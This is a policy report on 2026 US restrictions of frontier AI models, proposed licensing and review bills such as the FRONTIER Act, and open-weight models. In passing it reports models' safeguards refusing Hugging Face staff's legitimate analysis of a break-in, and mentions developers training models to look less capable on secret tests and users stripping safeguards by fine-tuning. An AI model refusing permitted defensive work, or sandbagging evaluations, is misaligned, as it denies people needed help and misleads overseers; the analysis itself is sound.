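| Model | Restricted from | Some access | Public access | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | None | 1 July | 18 days until the government lifted the controls, 19 until customers had the model back |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June | Never offered | 14 days for the organisations approved first |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also gives 18 days for Fable. The figure of 13 days for GPT-5.6 is right only if OpenAI would otherwise have launched the model publicly on 26 June, as Sam Altman said it had planned.

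Anthropic lost its best public model three days after launch, but it could still sell all its others. American customers lost access too, although the government had meant to restrict only foreigners. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. OpenAI's customers were less disrupted because GPT-5.6 was new and they could keep using their existing models.

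A small developer would have suffered more from the same letter. A start-up that sells only one model and spends $2 million a month would spend about $1.2 million during an 18-day shutdown, with no sales to cover it. It would also have fewer lawyers and engineers to send to Washington, so its shutdown might last longer.

### Review time and time in the lead

Even short waits matter if models go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a capability index. It found that models led the index for a median of 49 days. Fable's 18-day wait was 37 per cent of that time, and GPT-5.6's 13-day wait was 27 per cent. An 18-month review, the limit for new reactors, would last roughly eleven times as long as the median lead.

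The voluntary framework could also use up more of the lead than its 30-day limit suggests. Under the June order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. GPT-5.6's preview lasted 13 days, so a full 30-day review followed by a preview of that length would take 43 days.

Part of that time might not add to the delay, because a developer could run its own final tests during the government's review. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were as close to launch as possible, which leaves less work to do in parallel. The company's employees would also have limited access to the model during the review, which would slow their other projects if they rely on their newest model to write code.

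A long review of an AI model would be less damaging than the comparison with reactors, and its count of eleven lost leads, suggests. A model can earn money long after a rival has overtaken it, since a hospital that has built its records system around one model will not replace it every seven weeks. The seven-week figure also comes from a market in which developers could usually release models without waiting. If every developer had to wait 18 months, challengers would wait too, and each leader might stay ahead for longer. The developers would keep their places relative to one another, but their customers would have to wait and companies outside the review system would catch up.

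It also leaves out the benefit of waiting, which gives banks and hospitals time to fix software flaws that a model can find. No public evidence shows how much harm the delays of 2026 prevented. Anthropic says the technique in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. If so, withdrawing Fable achieved little beyond a stricter filter.

Reactors last far longer than AI models, so a delay is a smaller fraction of their useful lives. Eighteen months is 2.5 per cent of the life of a reactor that runs for 60 years, but the whole commercial life of a model that customers use for 18 months.

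### Did approval burden the leaders or favour them?

According to the moat argument, an approval requirement should burden small firms most. In these cases it burdened two of the largest developers. Anthropic also promised the government dedicated research teams and significant computing power, which a company with a weaker model did not have to provide. While Fable was unavailable, its users could turn to Anthropic's rivals.

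The framework's reported terms support the same conclusion. Axios' sources expect it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the United States now has an "ad hoc licensing regime" but argues that a more capable model needs more regulation. As he understands it, an American company whose models are only as good as China's can do more or less what it wants. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports a similar view, that companies trying to catch up could benefit because they face fewer regulatory obstacles.

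But a company that catches up would lose this exemption just as it began to compete seriously with the leaders. A start-up might do well for years with models below the threshold, then have to explain its first covered model to officials who already know OpenAI's engineers.

Access to officials is the main reason to think the leading companies gained. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to The Next Web, although the administration said it was also talking to many other companies. Nolan's source says only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the finished version. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries before the wide release of GPT-5.6. A company with ten employees would struggle to get a meeting with either secretary.

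Customers might also prefer reviewed models. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the framework will entrench "government-approved" closed models. Websites similarly favoured the biggest suppliers after the EU's privacy law took effect. Nobody has yet published figures showing that AI customers have switched to reviewed models.

The trusted-partner lists could also give some companies that use AI an advantage over their competitors. More than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 before anyone else. If two firms compete to find flaws in hospital software and only one is on the list, that firm can offer a better service and take business from the other for as long as the restriction lasts.

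Anthropic's experience fits poorly with the idea that access to officials protects a company. It had worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies for weeks, and the government still restricted its models three days after launch. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and waited a few days less. This might reflect OpenAI's better relations with the administration, which had been fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Defense Department decision. Other possible explanations are that a model nobody is using yet may be easier to delay, and that no outside company is known to have reported a flaw in GPT-5.6 before its launch. One case of each kind is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

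The cases provide even less evidence about how approval affects new entrants. Both companies were already leaders, and both got their models onto the market within three weeks, so nobody has seen what happens when officials refuse a small developer. Rogers needed 35 years of reclassifications to measure how approval affected new medical device companies. If an investor decided in July 2026 not to fund a frontier laboratory because of the export controls, that decision would not appear in any statistics yet.

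On this evidence, requiring approval does not necessarily burden small firms more than large ones, because a high threshold can exempt the small ones. The stronger concern is who sets the threshold and who is allowed to read it.

### The objection to secret and discretionary approval

The government has good reason to keep its tests of hacking ability secret, because a developer who saw them could train a model to appear less capable on them. But the framework itself is not classified. An official told The Next Web that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

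This puts companies that officials have not briefed at a disadvantage. A start-up that has nearly finished a model that might count as state of the art can ask the government whether the framework covers the model, but it can't check the terms first or plan its launch around them. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that such firms may not submit their models because they know too little about the process. If they don't submit them and officials later disapprove, they risk the treatment Anthropic received.

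Conner raised the same problem in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that the public still lacked in October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. His article for the Center for American Progress gives examples of how officials could abuse their discretion. A president could delay one company's model and approve a model from a competitor in which his family had invested, or secretly give one political party early access before an election. Conner does not claim that any of this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

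The Cato Institute, which opposes much government regulation, reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. It objects that the government can block a model without meeting any set criteria or publishing its reasons, and that companies cannot appeal. It expects this to encourage cronyism, and fears that a president could punish a developer for the opinions its chatbot expresses. It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

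One of Anthropic's customers sued, so Cato goes too far when it concludes that a company has no way to challenge such action in court. Still, a judge can do little to test reasons the government has not written down. Cato also says the controls had little or no justification. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern some factual basis, even though the worldwide restriction had no precedent.

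These complaints are almost the opposite of the usual complaint about the NRC, that it requires too much procedure. That procedure also protects applicants. The NRC told Oklo what its rejected application lacked, and the law normally requires the Commission to license a finished plant that passes the legal tests. Anthropic had no equivalent protection on 12 June.

Giving written reasons and hearing appeals would take some staff time, so a fairer process might not have cleared Fable in 18 days. Anthropic, which lost the most from the informal system, still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner proposes giving the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review, and some bills in Congress would put a version of that power into law. Kessler told the House committee that he expected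 the government to develop more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

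## What the AI bills of 2026 would demand, and of whom

Most of the AI safety bills that members of Congress proposed in 2026 would make large developers publish safety plans, report accidents and let outsiders check their work, but would not make developers wait for permission to release a model. Several would let officials stop a model in an emergency. Representative Jayapal's federal charter would be a true licence, but it is not yet a bill. Whether the other proposals would protect incumbents depends largely on which companies they cover.

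### The proposals compared

The bill with the most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes the seven weeks between the two as fast for Congress. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill's override has no time limit but covers a narrower set of state rules, those on transparency, auditing and incident reports.

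Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

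Three other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Under the outline, states could adopt stricter rules. Senator Mark Warner's separate proposal, also called the SAFE AI Act, would have a federal standards institute lead the testing of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

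The law firm Crowell & Moring also summarises two more bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

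Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation should require independent monitors inside all AI companies.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), another law firm's summary, takes the thresholds below from a framework Anthropic published in June.

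| Proposal | Who or what it covers | What needs permission | Who decides | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies | Only acting as an official assessor, though officials can stop a model in an emergency | Commerce Department | 45 days at most for a first emergency order | Hearing, then federal court |
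| Trahan's revision | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | No new permission reported | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier developers | Nothing announced, apart from the emergency power | — | — | "Due process" promised |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain large developers | Nothing before release, but officials can order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security | — | — |
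| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | Release is banned and development paused | Congress, in the bill itself | Pause lasts until the new agency exists | — |
| Schiff's monitors | All AI companies | Nothing announced | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Nothing before release, but a court can halt a model | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | — | The case starts in court |
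| Jayapal's charter | Every AI company | Doing business, and releasing a high-risk system | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | — | — |

A dash means that the announcement or summary gives no detail on the point.

Jayapal's charter is a licence because the government could refuse it before a company began work. A ban is not a licence, because no company could get permission however safe its model was. The Sanders and Casar bill could still lead to a licence if the new agency later decided who may resume development. Representative Ro Khanna is planning a similar bill, which Crowell & Moring describes as including criminal penalties for employees who deploy "unauthorized systems". That phrase suggests that some official would authorise other systems.

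On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than his company's draft. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline for legislation includes risk assessments before a company trains a model, independent tests, and authority for the government to block models it considers unsafe. If developers had to wait for the test results before releasing a model, this would be release approval. He also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. That wait would slow the leading companies most, because they would have such models first, and it could help others catch up.

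### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier depends only on computing power. It covers any company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. For the higher tiers, a company must also meet both a revenue test and a spending test, which cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
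|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, register, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

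The auditor in the middle tier checks whether the company followed its own plan, while the licensed assessor in the top tier judges whether the plan is good enough. For example, a company might plan to ask each new model 20 questions about biological weapons. It would pass the audit if it asked all 20, but the assessor could still conclude that 20 were too few.

The FRONTIER Act calls these assessors independent verification organizations. They have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A bad verdict would not stop a release. The company would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it would respond, and the assessor would give an opinion on that response within another seven.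 Regulations under the Act must specify when corrective action is mandatory, so officials might later give the verdict more force.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this system of private assessors and campaigns for it, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. As introduced, the bill gives officials few options between a critical report and an emergency order.

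Registration for large developers is less like a licence than it looks, because the Act gives officials no power to refuse a company's statement on the ground that a model is dangerous. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company still may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model until it has filed the statement and paid a fee, and the penalty is $10,000 for each day without a statement.

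The double test produces some odd results. Each of these invented companies has trained a model above the compute threshold:

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established technology company | $600 billion | $90 billion | Very large |
| Fast-growing laboratory | $4 billion | $12 billion | Large |
| Research laboratory with nothing to sell | $0 | $6 billion | Frontier developer |
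| Start-up | $80 million | $300 million | Frontier developer |

The research laboratory spends 20 times as much as the start-up but has the same duties. It would not have to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor until it had earned more than $50 million, even if it used a dangerous model internally for years. A spending test alone, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, would cover the laboratory.

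In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups out. That is a fair description of the top tier, but a start-up that trained a large enough model would still fall into the lowest tier and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules.

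### How officials could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the challenge within 30 days of the request. If the company asks that day, it gets a decision by 31 March. The provisional order then lapses within a week unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, and in any case it lapses by 15 April. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

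A company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but until that order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company might therefore lose up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the government was right. That is nearly as long as a model typically leads Epoch AI's index (49 days).

The procedure would still give companies more protection than Anthropic had in June. Every order would have to describe the danger and state what the company must do for the government to lift the order. The Act would also stop other officials, including the President, from using other powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign government.

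Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court before it could act. Baker Botts reports that only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only for near-term risks of similar size from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Having to go to court would protect a small company from an official who favoured its rivals, but the government would need enough evidence to persuade a judge while the danger was still developing.

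### What $30 million a year would mean

The effect of these rules on competition depends on what compliance costs. Assume that it costs $30 million a year, an invented figure for staff, tests, audits and assessors. If companies of every size had to pay it, the burden would fall quickly with size:

| Yearly revenue | $30 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.6% |
| $500 million | 6% |
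| $50 million | 60% |

A company with $50 million in revenue might have to close or sell itself to a competitor. A rule that applied only to companies with more than $5 billion in yearly revenue would avoid that problem by exempting the two smaller companies.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are totals for three years, so they are lower than they first appear. A company that just passes the top revenue test earns about $1.67 billion a year, and $30 million would be 1.8 per cent of its annual revenue. For a company that just passes the middle test, which earns about $17 million a year, it would be 180 per cent.

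Revenue is a poor measure of what the second company can afford, though. It must also have spent at least $1 billion, presumably of investors' money, on AI development in those three years, or about $333 million a year. The $30 million is 9 per cent of that annual spending. For a company at the bottom of the top tier, which spends at least $3.3 billion a year, it is 0.9 per cent.

The middle tier also has fewer duties. If these cost $3 million a year instead of $30 million, they would take 0.9 per cent of development spending, the same share as for the smallest companies in the top tier. If they cost $15 million, they would take 4.5 per cent. Tiers can therefore remove much of the disadvantage of being small, but only if the cost of the duties falls roughly in line with company size.

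Anthropic's framework would put more of the burden on medium-sized companies, because a company has to meet only one of its financial thresholds. A developer of very large models that earns $600 million a year from AI and spends $400 million a year on it would have $1.8 billion of revenue and $1.2 billion of spending over three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would therefore be a large developer and would not need a licensed assessor. If Anthropic's draft keeps the framework's thresholds, the same company would need regular outside evaluation, and $30 million would be 5 per cent of its annual revenue.

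That is a reason to look closely at who proposed the lower threshold, but it does not show that the threshold is wrong. A company with a $400 million budget could train a dangerous model, and an outside evaluator might find the danger before criminals did.

### When a company grows

A company that crosses one of the FRONTIER Act's thresholds after the law is in force would normally have 90 days to meet the new duties. Companies seem unlikely to stay small to avoid the highest threshold, though opponents of thresholds worry that they will, as Americans for Prosperity predicted of an AI licence. A company that kept its three-year revenue below $5 billion would save $30 million a year but usually give up far more in sales. A company with no assessor ready might be tempted to delay a product launch by a month or two.

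The 36-month window has a larger effect on fast-growing companies. Suppose a company spends $500 million in its first year, $2 billion in its second and $6 billion in its third. Its $8.5 billion total keeps it out of the top tier, even though it now spends as much in a year as some very large developers. If it spends $10 billion in its fourth year, its three-year total will reach $18 billion, and only during that year will it cross the spending line. The delay gives a challenger time to grow before it needs a licensed assessor, but its models might become dangerous during the same period.

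The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and safety evaluation toward the total that determines a company's tier. A company that has spent $9.9 billion could therefore enter the top tier by spending another $100 million on protecting its models from theft. Excluding security and evaluation from the total would remove this small penalty for being careful.

Revenue and spending by affiliates also count, so a large company could not avoid the top tier by splitting its AI work between two subsidiaries. But the Act defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", so a laboratory that a large company owns directly might argue that its parent's revenue doesn't count. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it in a few words.

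### Cheaper computing

A fixed compute threshold will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. On chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $56 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the hourly price halved every two years, the same run would cost $7 million after six years, and many start-ups could afford it.

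Under the FRONTIER Act, such a start-up would have to publish a report on its model and disclose serious incidents, but the spending test would keep it out of the higher tiers. The same threshold would harm competition much more if every developer above it needed a permit for a training run.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem. They let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, without lowering the price of 10²⁶ operations. If the operations needed for a dangerous ability fell 44-fold, as the training cost did in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a model that now requires 10²⁶ would require about 2 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. The developer could then release it without filing even the lowest tier's report.

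The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run much of the system, would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise them but not lower them. A review could therefore exempt start-ups from rules that no longer suited them, but Congress would have to pass another law to bring a small, dangerous model under the Act.

The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for leaving most technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon go out of date. The compute threshold is an exception. Letting officials lower it would make the law more adaptable, but start-ups would be less sure of staying exempt, and an official could lower it to bring a particular company under the law.

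### Too few licensed assessors

The top tier depends on assessors, a profession that the FRONTIER Act would have to create. They would need to understand frontier models and prove their independence from the AI industry, which employs many of the people with that knowledge. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the law passed to write the licensing rules.

Developers' duty to hire an assessor would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor with room for a client, so if nobody were licensed, developers would not have to hire one. A shortage of assessors would not delay releases, because companies do not need a favourable report before they launch a model. In these respects the bill avoids the bottleneck that applicants faced at the NRC.

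The risk is greater for a company that enters the top tier later. Suppose three assessors have licences in 2030, and existing developers have booked all their staff. A new entrant to the tier would have 90 days to hire an assessor, after which it could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, that is $365 million a year, 12 times the assumed cost of compliance. A court might impose much less if the company had tried to find an assessor, but the Act does not excuse the company. Exempting companies that could show every assessor had turned them down would solve this.

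A shortage of assessors could also raise prices. The NRC charges every applicant a published hourly rate, but an assessor could charge whatever a developer would pay. If the fee rose from $10 million to $40 million, an established company could absorb it more easily than one that had just entered the tier.

To attract assessors, the Act would make them immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Small firms could enter the business more easily, because they would not need insurance against a billion-dollar disaster. But the immunity would also remove much of the financial risk of doing poor work.

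Fathom expects competition and the threat of losing a licence to keep assessors honest. It wants them to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare to show which assessors are careless. An assessor that approved everything might go ten years without a disaster. Developers would choose and pay their own assessors, and some would prefer a lenient one. The Act bars middle-tier companies from making an auditor's payment depend on the result. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed assessors to the Under Secretary.

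The Act allows an official to order a second assessment of the same developer at any time. This could catch some careless work, but it would take up more of the scarce assessors' time.

### What the NRC's experience suggests about the remedies

Decision deadlines work only if the law specifies what happens when officials miss them. If the NRC misses a deadline, the applicant keeps waiting, but under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order lapses if the Secretary does not act in time.

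The same approach is riskier for a check before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which federal testers must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If they miss the deadline, the developer can go ahead. If testers could examine 10 models a year and developers submitted 15, five would reach the public without a complete test, whereas under a licence they would wait. The NRC's loss of senior staff shows how easily an agency can end up with too little capacity for its work, and a deadline would not fix that shortage.

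A deadline can also shift delay into the talks before an application, which in X-energy's case lasted seven years. The FRONTIER Act has no application for officials to postpone, but they could still privately ask a company to hold back a model. The company could sue, because the Act allows lawsuits when officials restrict a model outside the Act's procedure, but a small developer might be reluctant to sue the department that regulates it.

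The record on appeals is mixed. The seven-year dispute over the Turkey Point reactors suggests that AI hearings need strict time limits. The FRONTIER Act sets a 30-day limit. Only the developer could request a hearing under the Act, so outsiders who thought the Secretary had lifted an order too early could not. The department that issued the order would also hold the hearing, though the Secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it was adequate. Written reasons, like those the NRC gave Oklo, may be as valuable to a small company as an appeal.

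The FRONTIER Act would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for assessors. The office would count the assessors, judge whether they could meet demand, assess their independence and look for barriers to entry. Its reports might reveal a shortage before it shut out a new company, but the office could only recommend a solution, which Congress might not adopt. Congress has kept the NRC's mandatory hearing, for example, even though researchers recommended abolishing it. The reports would be more useful if any shortage they revealed automatically extended the 90-day deadline for hiring an assessor.

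The clearest warning from nuclear power is about changing the rules while companies are building. The Under Secretary would have to review the requirements for safety plans at least once a year and could tighten them while a developer was training a model. Changes to the thresholds would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations, but the bill gives no similar protection against changes to the safety requirements. Applying the same delay and limit to those changes would make training runs easier to plan, but officials would need an exception for newly discovered dangers that could not wait six months.

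## What licensing would do to open-weight models

A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can obey most orders a regulator might give. It can switch the model off, block a customer or add a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of these things to the copies other people have downloaded. A licence written on the assumption that the developer stays in control would therefore be much harder on open-weight models than on closed ones, even if the same rules applied to both.

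### What the developer can no longer do

Two of the four outcomes that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for a tested model require continuing control: the developer watches for new dangers after release, or checks customers' identities. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, because it does not know who is running the model or why. The only remaining outcomes are unrestricted release and no release. An examiner with moderate doubts might approve a closed model on conditions but have to refuse the same model with open weights. Just Security makes a similar objection to export controls on open models, arguing that the controls would force developers to check who their users are and so destroy the open access that defines these models.

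Other people also change an open model after its release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen models alone. If each one needed approval, an agency that cleared 100 a week would take 29 years to clear them all.

The developer of an open model may also earn very little from it. Any company with enough servers can host the model and charge for access, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If a review costs $10 million, the developer of a closed model can recover the money from subscriptions, but the developer of an open model would pay the same amount while much of the model's income went to other companies.

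### Three developers and three kinds of licence

The effect of a licence depends on who is publishing the weights and what needs permission.

| Who publishes the weights | Company licence | Permit for a training run | Release approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American firm with a frontier model | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Small group that modifies a published model | Applies only if the law covers firms of every size | Usually does not apply | Could apply, but is hard to enforce |
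| Developer in China | Does not apply | Does not apply | Reaches only American hosts and customers |

Suppose Meta trains a frontier model and wants to publish the weights. A company licence could require it to test the model and protect the weights from theft until publication. But withdrawing the licence, the government's main threat, would have no effect on a model that was already public. A permit for the training run would come too early, since nobody would yet know what the model could do. Release approval would be the last point at which officials could prevent publication. If they refused, Meta could still ask to sell access to the model through a website. Release approval might then turn some open models into closed ones, leaving customers with one supplier instead of perhaps fifty.

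Suppose three programmers download a published model and train it further on medical questions, using 10²¹ operations, one hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ threshold. At the prices and chip speeds assumed earlier for a large training run, this would cost about $556. If the law counted only the group's own computation, the programmers would not need a permit, even if they were training the model to help hackers. If it also counted the computation used to train the original model, they might need the same permit as Meta.

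Officials could require approval to release modified versions of a model, but a group that modified one could upload it anonymously or run it privately. They would do better to examine the original model more thoroughly and test what it could do after a hostile user had trained it further.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, does not need American permission to train a model in China or publish its weights there. The US government could forbid American cloud companies to host the model and American businesses to use it. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei argued that such a ban would not address his fear of cyberattacks and biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim.

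According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on its trade blacklist as of mid-October. It was relying more on restricting what public bodies could buy.

### The open letter of July 2026

Amodei was responding to Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter had 25 signatories on 24 July, the day it appeared (Lichtenberg, 2026), 35 by a later count, and more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August.

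The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or start-up use an advanced model without paying a frontier developer for every task or being locked in to one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But closed models can also fail, and outsiders may not notice. They think defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company's staff.

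The July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that open-weight models can help defenders. When the company's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute, the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. A developer of closed models could avoid some of these refusals by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

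Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed the letter. Its chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the power to cut off a user comes from the developer's contract and so affects only its own customers. In his view, the people Amodei worries about were never customers. That seems too strong, since a criminal can open an account with a closed developer, which can close it if it notices the misuse. But the criminal can then download an open model, so closing the account achieves less than it appears to. Krikorian also points out that two developers can turn the same open model into a scam-call operation and a nurse-advice hotline. A rule about products would treat the two differently, whereas a licence for the weights would treat them the same way.

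He reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4 per cent of the money. Both figures come from a Mozilla report. If they describe the same market, closed models earn about 12 times as much for each unit of use. The share of use is uncertain, though. According to Business Standard (2026), nearly a third of the text that OpenRouter processed in late 2025 went through open-weight models. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models, so its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for a share of 20 per cent, which would halve the ratio to 6. With either share, open developers have much less income to pay for a licence.

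Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. The news site The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many signatories want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after the letter appeared, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models.

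Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline to sign. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because cheap open models compete with the closed ones it sells.

### Why a check before release may matter more for open weights

The main argument for reviewing an open model before release is that the release can't be undone. In the earlier invented example, a review was worth an average of $100 million per model if officials could stop a released model after a fifth of the damage, and $500 million if they could not stop it. Officials can do very little to stop a model whose weights are public, so the same review would be worth up to five times as much for an open model as for a closed one.

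Safeguards do not remove the difference. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that users can strip them from a published model by training it further or get round them with carefully chosen requests.

Amodei wants to require tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt less capable ones. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. In software, by contrast, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw the day after finding it. The balance between attackers and defenders may therefore differ between dangers, which is a reason to test for each one.

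Officials must still decide what to do when a test gives a worrying result. The essay *Responsibility follows control* accepts that the strongest argument for blocking an open release is that a release cannot be undone, but it would require extraordinary evidence before any block. It would allow one only if safeguards in products, and rules on how people use them, could not prevent a serious danger in time. Under that standard, officials would probably allow the release of a model that writes convincing scam emails, since banks and email companies can filter scams, but they might block one that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

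The US government, by contrast, has exempted open-weight models. On 4 August, White House officials told AI companies that the government's voluntary testing framework would not cover these models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation. Tech Policy Press notes that the exemption also seems to cover American developers such as Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. An earlier export rule, from January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the law firm Perkins Coie notes that it did not control open weights.

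Because of the exemption, a developer whose release is permanent faces fewer requirements under the framework than one that can withdraw its model. A company could avoid the review by publishing the weights, although few would give away a model that cost $1 billion just to avoid a month's delay.

### A lag of about four months

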